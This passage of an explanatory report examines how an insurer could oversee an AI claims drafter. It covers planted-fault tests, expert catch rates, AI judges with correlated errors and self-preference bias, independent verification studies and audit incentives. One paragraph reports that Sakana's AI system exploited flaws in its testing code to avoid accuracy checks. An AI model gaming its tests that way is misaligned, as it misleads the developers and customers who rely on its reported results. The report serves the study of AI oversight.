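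The faults should be about as hard to spot as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 29 per cent of errors of two points and 55 per cent of errors of four points. They often recognised a bad rating without changing their own. The insurer should therefore score what the expert did with the letter, because a doubt in the comments box does not stop the letter from going out.

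The insurer can check that its test is realistic by using a ratio that Ghanem proposes for any pair of builder and checker. The ratio divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted by somebody else. To find the errors that the experts missed, the validators check a sample of approved drafts by hand. If the experts miss 45 per cent of the drafter's own errors but only 30 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the planted errors are too easy or too unlike the drafter's own.

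The experts' 70 per cent catch rate covers only the drafts that reach them. At the insurer, 200 of the 500 wrong drafts never reach an expert. The experts catch 210 of the other 300, so the whole process catches 42 per cent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about review at the largest AI developers, proposes planting flaws across everything the AI agents do and counting those that neither software nor people catch. If the insurer's validators planted 50 realistic flaws before the software chose which drafts to hold, they should expect the whole process to catch about 21.

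The insurer can also compare the number of drafts its experts change with the number that are wrong. Ghanem says someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't reviewing. If the experts changed 48 of the 2,400 drafts they received, they caught at most 16 per cent of the 300 wrong ones.

### From an overturned draft to a repair

Gaube and colleagues separate oversight of individual outputs from oversight of the whole system, and want reviewers to report problems they can't fix themselves. An expert at the insurer who corrects a double excess in one letter helps one customer, but only the digital team can stop the drafter from repeating the mistake.

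Each time an expert changes or rejects a draft, the software records the version of the system, the type of claim, the relevant policy clause and the expert's reason. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar records for AI developers' own research. They would show what kind of human review an output had, if any, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had, how severe they were, and whether anyone found them during review, after it or only once the output was in use. The insurer also records errors it learns of through complaints, since those got past the checkpoint.

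Every week, the validators sort the overturned drafts by whether the cause was a fault in the drafter, an ambiguous policy or a mistake by the expert. If the drafter was at fault, they report the pattern to the digital team and look for customers who received the same error in letters that were not held for review. The insurer reopens the system's approval when the share of drafts that experts change exceeds a limit set for each type of claim. For storm claims, experts usually change 8 per cent of drafts, and the limit is 15 per cent in any month with at least 100 reviews.

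A sudden fall in changes needs investigating too, because either the drafter has improved or the experts have stopped looking. Another round of planted faults will show which. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* would also measure the time from an AI agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a review, and from the review to a fix. If the insurer's experts spot a new fault within a day but the repair takes six weeks, hiring more experts won't help much.

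### Who should review

An expert is someone who could determine whether the claim is true without relying on the drafter. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues use, say an effective overseer also needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their attention, and the motivation to do the job well. A new graduate with a checklist lacks the knowledge, and an experienced handler at the end of a ten-hour shift may lack the attention.

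Members of the digital team should not be reviewers, because they share the drafter's assumptions and each rejection counts against their own work. Ghanem would also exclude anyone from the team that operates the system. People whose targets depend on speed are also a poor choice. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

This is a problem for the insurer, whose experts work in a department that is accountable for how fast it settles claims. The insurer can keep them there but stop judging their performance on speed, and have the risk department report the team's catch rate and false overturn rate.

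Finding the next generation of experts may be harder. A partner who leads KPMG India's data and AI practice wrote in Business Today in October 2026 that claims specialists used to learn by doing junior work and having it corrected, and that companies often automate this work first. A team that reviewed 50 decisions a day may soon have to review 500, while fewer people have the experience to review any. He recommends periods of hands-on work, practice reviews alongside the AI and collections of cases with planted errors. He also wants reviewing to lead to better jobs, because few ambitious people will choose it otherwise. His article is an opinion piece and gives no results, but Gaube and colleagues also worry that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise to oversee it.

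Current experts need practice too. Ghanem recommends that reviewers regularly do the task unaided, and that the organisation measure how many planted faults they catch without help. The insurer could pick 300 claims at random each month and have trainees and experts settle them by hand. At half an hour each, this would take 150 hours a month. It would also give the validators 300 answers a month produced without the drafter.

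## The case for automated checks instead of expert review

On the figures assumed so far, the insurer's checkpoint takes 400 hours of expert time a month and catches 42 per cent of the wrong drafts. Critics of expert review doubt that hiring more experts would help much. They argue that reviewers often take the blame for a system's errors without reducing them. They also say that software can check all 10,000 drafts far faster than experts could, and that AI models now do many of these tasks better than their reviewers.

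### Blame without control

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some only restrict fully automated decisions. Others call for officials to be free to depart from an algorithm's advice. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official also understands the system and weighs all the relevant evidence.

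According to most of the experiments Green cites, people can't reliably do what these policies require. He finds that, as a result, the policies make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to front-line staff who have little control over it.

One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Elish's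 term for a person in the detective's position, "moral crumple zone", which is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A claims expert at the insurer could end up in the same position. If she approves a letter that deducts the excess twice, the file will show that a qualified person checked it, but not that the digital team wrote the faulty instruction or that the head of technology wanted an early launch.

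Green also points out that organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He considers checking a prediction harder than making one. Checking is probably hardest for predictions such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, because a judge has no correct answer to compare with the score. It is easier for a claims expert, who can look up the excess in the policy.

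However, Green does not propose replacing reviewers with software. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He would leave decisions mainly or wholly to an algorithm only if they need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy enough for the stakes. That might include calculating an excess, but would not include judging whether a customer's account of a burglary is believable. His argument gives reason to doubt reviewers, but supporters of automated checks still need evidence that software does better.

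### Speed, volume and skill

Automated checks are much faster than the insurer's experts, who take ten minutes to review a single draft. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested automated judges on 5,003 items. Each item was a text, such as an essay or a chatbot's reply, to be judged on one criterion. Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written answers, took 29 seconds to judge them all and cost about six cents. Three inexpensive language models took from 14 minutes to an hour and 45 minutes and cost about $2 to $20.

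Hiring also falls behind if the work keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the review load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. But the paper also rejects AI verification as a solution, because somebody must verify the verifier. A person who approves an output because an untested checker passed it has certified something that nobody reviewed. Greater accuracy may not be enough either. If the insurer halved its drafter's error rate to 2.5 per cent but tripled the number of drafts, wrong drafts would rise from 500 to 750 a month.

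Whether models judge better than people depends on the task. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each human rater with the average of the others, and the automated judges with the average of all the raters. On one set of chatbot replies, the raters matched the average 61.7 per cent of the time and the best automated judge 69.4 per cent. On a similar set, the raters matched it 72.6 per cent of the time and the best judge 60.6 per cent. On answers to everyday questions, the judges beat the raters, but none did significantly better than a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer.

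### Four kinds of automated checker

Suppose a customer paid the insurer £600 for a year's motor cover and wants to cancel after four months. The chat assistant drafts a reply promising her £400 for the eight unused months. But the policy allows no refund to anyone who has claimed during the year, and she claimed for a broken windscreen in the second month.

A fixed rule could hold any reply that contains both the word "refund" and a sum of money. Rules like this are cheap, and anyone can read them and see what they do. This one would stop the promise, but it would also hold correct replies about refund amounts and let through "we'll put £400 back on your card".

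The software could instead compare the reply with a trusted record. It would look up the customer in the claims register, find the windscreen claim and block the refund. This method fails if the register is out of date, or if the answer depends on something nobody recorded, such as what a member of staff told her on the phone.

Recomputation means getting the answer again by another method. A separate program would take the premium, the dates and the claims history, calculate a refund of £0 and block the reply because it gives £400. The program's independence depends on who wrote it. If the digital team built it from a specification that left out the rule about claims, it would also calculate £400.

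The fourth kind of checker is a second AI model acting as a judge. It receives the reply, the policy wording and the customer's file, and looks for any promise the policy does not allow. It can recognise a promise however the assistant words it, and can assess qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a refusal letter fully explains the refusal. But it may overlook the same exception that the assistant overlooked.

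Checks that use rules, records or recomputation are less likely to repeat a language model's misreading of a policy, but they cover only what somebody thought to program or record. To replace an expert who reads the whole letter, the insurer would need an AI judge, whose value would depend on how often it makes the same mistakes as the model that drafted the letter.

### When two models make the same mistake

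Different models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Shared errors matter when one model marks another's work, because a judge that relies on its own answers will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself.

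Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by using other models' errors to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most, measured by how well software could compress their responses together. The insurer could use this measure to choose a judge unlike its drafter, though Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

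Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models working as judges. Each judge had to say which of two responses was better, and the researchers compared its choice with a trusted answer. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The table gives the results for 400 pairs of responses, with tied votes counted as wrong.

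| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, from five small open models with two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those six large models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

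The most accurate judges shared the most errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Among the six large models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between the three from Google. Adding small models brought in more independent evidence, but the vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best judges, so an organisation can't choose a panel on independence alone.

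Professional questions produce similar results. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult clinical cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and the paper concludes that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion". It selected cases on which leading models fail, so results on routine cases should be better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the majority often outvoted it.

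Panels of models do best on calculations. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Two of the six were marking errors, and the other four came from shared conventions, such as giving an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so models that err independently will rarely reach the same wrong number. Agreement between two models on a refund of £187.40 is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on whether an exception applies, a question with only two possible answers.

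People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters. If claims work is similar, a handler who is less accurate overall than the AI judge could still catch errors that the judge and the model it checks both miss.

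### Judges that favour their own answers

AI judges also tend to rate their own outputs too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models showed the bias. Because the study compares rankings of the same answer, a model does not appear biased simply for writing good answers. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

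Clear criteria do not stop AI judges from favouring their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can verify, such as an instruction to avoid commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it if they had produced it themselves. On a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own work as in unrelated models' work. However, 97 per cent of its verdicts on that test were correct, so the ratio may be based on a small number of errors. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias on the instruction test but did not eliminate it.

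Not every model favors its own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but almost none in two weaker Claude models, and Llama 3 8B penalized its own output. Claude and GPT judges also gave higher scores to other models in their own families.

Some apparent favouritism may be shared error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model may accept its own wrong answer because the question is hard for it, and might equally accept a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. The paper proposes using the rate at which it accepts the other model's wrong answers as the baseline. The cause matters to the insurer because a judge from another company should reduce favouritism but will do less about errors that most models share. Using a different family of models for the judge is still a sensible precaution.

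### An AI judge compared with physicians

The Mayo Clinic did not take that precaution, and its judge still performed well. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied an assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 132 simulated questions, then applied them unchanged to 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians had independently assessed each exchange and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician when necessary.

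The judge and the physicians chose the same category, out of four, in 93.1 per cent of exchanges. The physicians considered 357 responses wrong, and the judge caught 322 of them, a catch rate of 90.2 per cent. It also flagged 50 of the 928 correct responses, a false overturn rate of 5.4 per cent. In half of those 50 cases, it flagged a generally relevant response as incomplete or not specific enough.

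The judge's instructions may explain part of this result. They set out the physicians' criteria as a series of steps, and the judge received approved medical guidance with each response. The physicians also counted a response as wrong if the assistant had failed to find an answer, which is probably easier to spot than a confident false statement. Collaco and colleagues did not compare the judge with one from another model family, and they warn that using related models and overlapping evidence may have affected the results. They also cite a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best AI judge matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria.

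The judge's flags would be less reliable at the insurer, where only 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, compared with 28 per cent of the assistant's responses at the Mayo Clinic. With the same rates, an AI judge would flag about 451 of the insurer's 500 wrong drafts and 512 of its 9,500 correct ones. Fewer than half of the flagged drafts would therefore be wrong, compared with 87 per cent of the flagged responses at the Mayo Clinic.

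### Software first, experts for the rest

Collaco and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a layered design in which software screens every response and physicians review those that are uncertain or could affect safety. They don't recommend replacing physicians.

At the insurer, the software would run the rules, record checks and recomputations on all 10,000 drafts, and then run the AI judge. If only the drafts flagged by the judge went to the experts, they would receive 963 a month, about 160 hours of work, instead of 2,400. If they still corrected 70 per cent of the wrong drafts they saw, they would catch 316 errors, compared with 210 under the present checkpoint. The layered design would do worse than the present one only if the judge flagged fewer than 300 of the 500 wrong drafts, a catch rate below 60 per cent, which could happen if the judge shares the drafter's misreadings.

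Adding layers of software may save money without catching many more errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested designs in which a cheap classifier passed its uncertain verdicts to a language model. Even with thresholds set using the correct answers, these designs beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models repeated its error 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if their errors were independent. An expert is a more useful last layer if her errors differ from the software's, but she can only correct the drafts that reach her.

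The insurer would therefore need to measure how many wrong drafts the judge passes. On these figures, 49 of about 9,040 passed drafts would be wrong, so a random sample of 300 would contain only one or two of them on average, too few to measure the error rate reliably. The validators would need much larger samples, or planted faults that resemble the drafter's own misreadings. In line with Green's argument, the insurer should hold the executive who approved the judge responsible for those 49 letters, rather than blame an expert.

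It would also need to find out how the flags affect the experts. If more than half of the flagged drafts turn out to be correct, experts may start to dismiss the flags, and their catch rate could fall below 70 per cent. The validators could test this by giving the same drafts to different experts, some with the judge's verdict and some without. Collaco and colleagues want trials of layered review to measure workload, time, cost and patient safety, and to check whether a judge still performs as well after its model changes.

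## Does separation find faults that builders miss?

Separate testers often find faults that the builders missed, but it is harder to show that separation is the reason. When the insurer's risk department tests the claims drafter, different people look at it, they use different claims, and their bonuses don't depend on the launch. Most studies of independent validation change at least two of these at once. The few direct comparisons come from ordinary software and are small and old.

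### Two NASA comparisons that disagree

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried separate testers on two projects around 1980 and got little benefit for the money it spent. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Jerry Page compared these projects with two similar ones that the same contractor had completed without separate testers. All four produced ground software for satellite operations. The separate team checked the requirements and the design, ran its own system tests, and reported every fault it found but did not fix any. It averaged about one full-time person and added 16 to 18 per cent to the development effort.

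| | Two earlier projects | Two projects with separate testers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Share of all errors found after handover to the maintenance team | 3.4% and 5.3% | 5.0% and 6.9% |
| Share of design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Effort to fix a late error, relative to the average error | 2.78 and 2.76 times | 2.88 and 2.76 times |

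The testers reduced the share of errors recorded from coding onwards that came from misread or ambiguous requirements by 84 to 90 per cent. These are usually the most expensive errors, because everything built later depends on the requirements. But in operation, both projects still had more errors per thousand lines than was normal for this kind of software.

Together the two projects cost about 85 per cent more than the earlier pair for the same amount of code. The testers' wages account for only part of the increase. The builders alone needed 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, compared with the usual 1.7, partly because they had to deal with a second team. Page called the experiment a "management headache". He also admitted that the laboratory had made many mistakes in its first attempt and expected a third attempt to go better.

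A study funded by NASA's Langley Research Center had the opposite result. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes two teams that built software from the same requirements, one with an independent checking group and one without. The team with the group found its errors earlier, removed them in much less time and produced a substantially more robust system. Arthur and Nance (2000) report in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* that this team detected errors a full phase earlier and spent half as much effort removing them.

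The Langley design is better in one respect, because both teams built the same product, but there was only one team of each kind. If the team with the checkers had better programmers, its results would look the same. A statistical test on hundreds of recorded faults can show that the two teams differed, but not that the checkers caused the difference. Arthur, Gupta and colleagues (1996), in *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection*, had already reported earlier detection and faster repair from a comparison with the same design. It may be the same experiment, so the two reports shouldn't count as two confirmations. Arthur also advocates independent testing, and in the subtitle of their paper, he and Nance call doing without it "a recipe for failure".

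Both studies found that separate testers catch some errors early, and Page's results suggest that these are mainly errors in the requirements. Their findings differ on whether the customer ends up with better software. Neither study is large enough to settle that, since one had only two projects on each side and the other had only one.

### What the Shuttle's reviewers found

Space Shuttle programme records give a better idea of what separate reviewers find in software that capable builders have already tested. In *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation*, Zelkowitz and Rus examined about 780 issues from 1988 to 1999 in the independent reviewers' database. About a third concerned documentation that did not match the software. Only 22 were in the two most severe categories, for problems that could destroy the spacecraft or stop it from completing its mission.

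Ten of those 22 concerned code from releases that the builders had tested and handed over before the reviewers arrived. An issue in the database was not always an error, and reviewers and builders often agreed to change nothing. Even so, the ten are fairly direct evidence that a second group can notice potentially serious problems that the first has let through. Zelkowitz and Rus had no comparable programme without reviewers, so they couldn't say how many the builders would eventually have found themselves.

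Some faults occur where two builders' systems meet. Different companies wrote the Shuttle's main flight software and its backup system, and the two had to exchange data. In its interim report, the National Research Council was concerned that the developers' testing had not removed the errors in how the two systems implemented this interface, which the independent contractor was testing. The insurer has a similar interface between the vendor's model and the digital team's software. Each builder may assume that the other has tested what happens when the model returns an incomplete answer.

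### Size, stakes and timing

Page's projects were small, typically about eight staff-years. He thought a separate team would become cost-effective at 10 to 12 staff-years for ground software, or at five or six for flight software, which has to be more reliable. A second team has to learn the system whatever its size, and on a small project that uses a large part of the budget. The core Shuttle software had 450,000 lines, compared with an average of 57,000 newly written lines in Page's environment.

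The stakes were also far higher for the Shuttle. The National Academies put the annual cost of its independent checking at $3.2 million, which the programme had planned to save by ending the work. Preventing one accident would have paid for many years of checking. A claims drafter's small size, perhaps a few pages of instructions and some connecting code, counts against having a separate team check it, but the 10,000 decisions it affects each month count in favour.

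The value of finding an error depends on when it is found. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) covers 695 errors that independent reviewers found in software for updating the Shuttle's settings on launch day. In components with a full set of requirements and design documents, the reviewers found 88 per cent of their errors before coding began, compared with 25 per cent in components without the full set. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 study by Radatz in which checking that began with the requirements saved 92 to 180 per cent of its own cost, while checking that began with the code saved only 20 to 28 per cent.

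Late starts can't explain Page's poor result, however, because his testers did examine the requirements. Size, low stakes and inexperience are better explanations.

The estimated savings are also less reliable than they look. Neal and colleagues took the cost of late errors from earlier studies instead of measuring what the repairs cost. They did not rank the 695 errors by severity and had no comparison group. One of them worked for Intermetrics, the company that did the checking, and Intermetrics' former manager for the project classified the reports by phase. A NASA conference presentation describes a 2008 agency study in which estimates of the return ranged from 1.5 to 12 times the cost, and there was no common way of calculating it. *Rocket science and big money* criticises a much larger claim, that independent checking had produced $1.6 billion of value. NASA reached that figure by multiplying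 the $19 million it spent in 2006 by an assumed return of 83 to 1.

The insurer would benefit from having the validators read the drafter's specification before the digital team writes any instructions. A claims expert could spot in an afternoon that the exception for customers in hospital is missing. Correcting it once the system is live means reopening claims.

### Separate programmers, the same mistakes

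Even people who never speak to each other can make the same mistake. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a program and accepting the majority answer, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases.

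They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth as many.

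The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these errors. Sharing a university didn't explain them either, since the common faults Knight and Leveson first analysed all affected programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

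About half of the faults found affected at least two programs. A second program would still have been useful, because the 27 programs failed 18,962 times and in about 80 per cent of those failures the other 26 all gave the right answer. One bad program accounted for half of the failures, so that share could be quite different in another set of programs. But the result fits the general pattern that separate checkers catch a good deal but miss more of the difficult cases than their independence would suggest.

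Knight and Leveson did not claim that the method never works. They had tested it on one problem, using short programs written mostly by people with less than a year's professional experience. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The argument matters again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to generate many programs from one specification, although AI models share many of their errors too.

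This is a reason for the insurer's validators to start from the policy wording and also to focus on cases that people find confusing, such as one storm reported on two forms.

### A sepsis model in someone else's hospital

The best-known outside validation of a medical prediction model used different testers, different patients and a different definition of a correct answer from the developer's own validation. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

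Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had an area under the curve of 0.63. This figure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic's own documents, and studies it had published with researchers at other health systems, reported 0.76 to 0.83.

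At the alert level that Michigan used, the model caught 33 per cent of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and missed about 1,700. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* says Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, about ten times as many as the University of Michigan used, so too small a sample was not the problem. Much of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use.

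In software terms, Epic's model did better at verification than at validation. It predicted what Epic had designed it to predict, but not what a doctor needed to know. Discovering this required someone to question the target, which Epic's own staff could have done by using Michigan's definition. But Epic's joint studies with other health systems had not produced such a low figure.

Later work at Michigan found a more basic weakness. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model at different points in a patient's stay. It ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but only 53 per cent, barely better than chance, when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seemed to be picking up signs that doctors already suspected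 sepsis. Epic had revised the model before this study was published. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

The insurer could make the same mistake with its claims drafter. If past claim files contain handlers' notes such as "looks doubtful", the drafter may score well on them by repeating the handlers' opinions. It would do worse on new claims, which have no such notes. Validators can check for this by removing everything that staff added to the old files after the claim arrived.

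### New data without new people

Medical AI systems often perform worse outside the hospital that supplied their data, no matter who tests them. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images and had been tested on data from both inside and outside the original source. Of the 86, 81 per cent did worse on the outside data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 49 per cent of the 86, and at least 0.10 for 24 per cent.

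A developer can obtain images from another hospital and run this test without hiring a validator, so the drop supports testing on new data more than it supports using outside validators. The drop is also an average over published studies, and researchers may be less willing to publish very poor results. Scanners, patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals, so the fault may be a poor match between the system and the place where someone wants to use it.

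This is a reason for a deployer to do some of its own validation, even if the vendor's tests were honest and thorough. The vendor may have tested its model on thousands of American claims, but the insurer's customers have British policies, and some of them write in Welsh.

### Outsiders who checked AI developers' results

Sometimes outsiders find a fault without any new data. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, said its AI system could rewrite programs for graphics chips to run 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers ran the published code, and one found that it made the work about three times slower. According to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had exploited flaws in the company's testing code to avoid accuracy checks.

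Sakana's staff could have run the same check. The outsiders had the same code and less information, but they doubted the result and had no announcement to protect. The case is good evidence that new people with different motives can find a fault the builders missed. The discovery also depended on Sakana publishing its code, which few sellers of business software do.

A gap between a developer's test result and an outsider's does not always reveal a fault. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. When Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tested the version that OpenAI released the following April, the model solved about 10 per cent. TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025) gives several possible reasons,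 including more computing power in OpenAI's test, a different set of problems and a different version of the model. OpenAI may have reported its test accurately, but a customer would still have been wrong to expect 25 per cent from the released version.

### What interviewers learned from two organisations

An outside assessment can also bring out problems that someone inside already knows about. Kim and colleagues tested their assurance process on two AI systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had abandoned it before the assessment. The other was a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

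They learned that the firm had built the tagging tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the staff who were meant to use it. One of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected the people seeking help but had no way to find out.

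These are serious faults, and a test on 300 past cases would not have revealed them. But the researchers did not discover them independently. They heard about them from the firm's own designer and project leader and from the agency's staff. The outsiders helped because they had a reason to ask and gave insiders somebody to tell. If the leaders had asked the same questions before work began, they might have saved the cost of the tagging tool.

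The pilot does not show whether outsiders find more errors in a system's outputs, because the researchers did not examine the system's data or measure its performance. They were also testing their own process, and they call the evidence exploratory. One of the six experts consulted couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment.

### Changing only the terms of the check

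The clearest evidence on incentives comes from pollution audits. Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each factory usually chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

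Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors on the new terms were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

The auditors came from the same profession and were measuring the same kinds of emissions, so new expertise or new data probably doesn't explain the result. All of them, including those who filed the false reports, worked for outside firms, but this separation had achieved very little while the factory chose and paid its auditor. The experiment doesn't show which of the new terms mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together. An auditor's reading is easier to verify than a judgement about whether a refusal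 letter is fair, so random rechecks might work less well for AI.

The insurer could copy most of these terms cheaply if it hires a testing firm. The chief risk officer would choose the firm and fix the fee in advance, and internal audit would have another person rescore 30 of the 300 claims.

### How the insurer could separate the effects

An organisation can find out what its own validators add without relying on old NASA projects. Suppose the digital team scores the drafter on 300 of the team's usual test claims and counts 9 errors. The team then scores the drafter on 300 new claims that the validators chose, without seeing the validators' verdicts, and counts 21 errors. The validators score the same 300 drafts and count 27.

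| Who scores the drafts | Which claims | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Digital team | Its usual 300 | 9 |
| Digital team | The validators' 300 | 21 |
| Validators | The validators' 300 | 27 |

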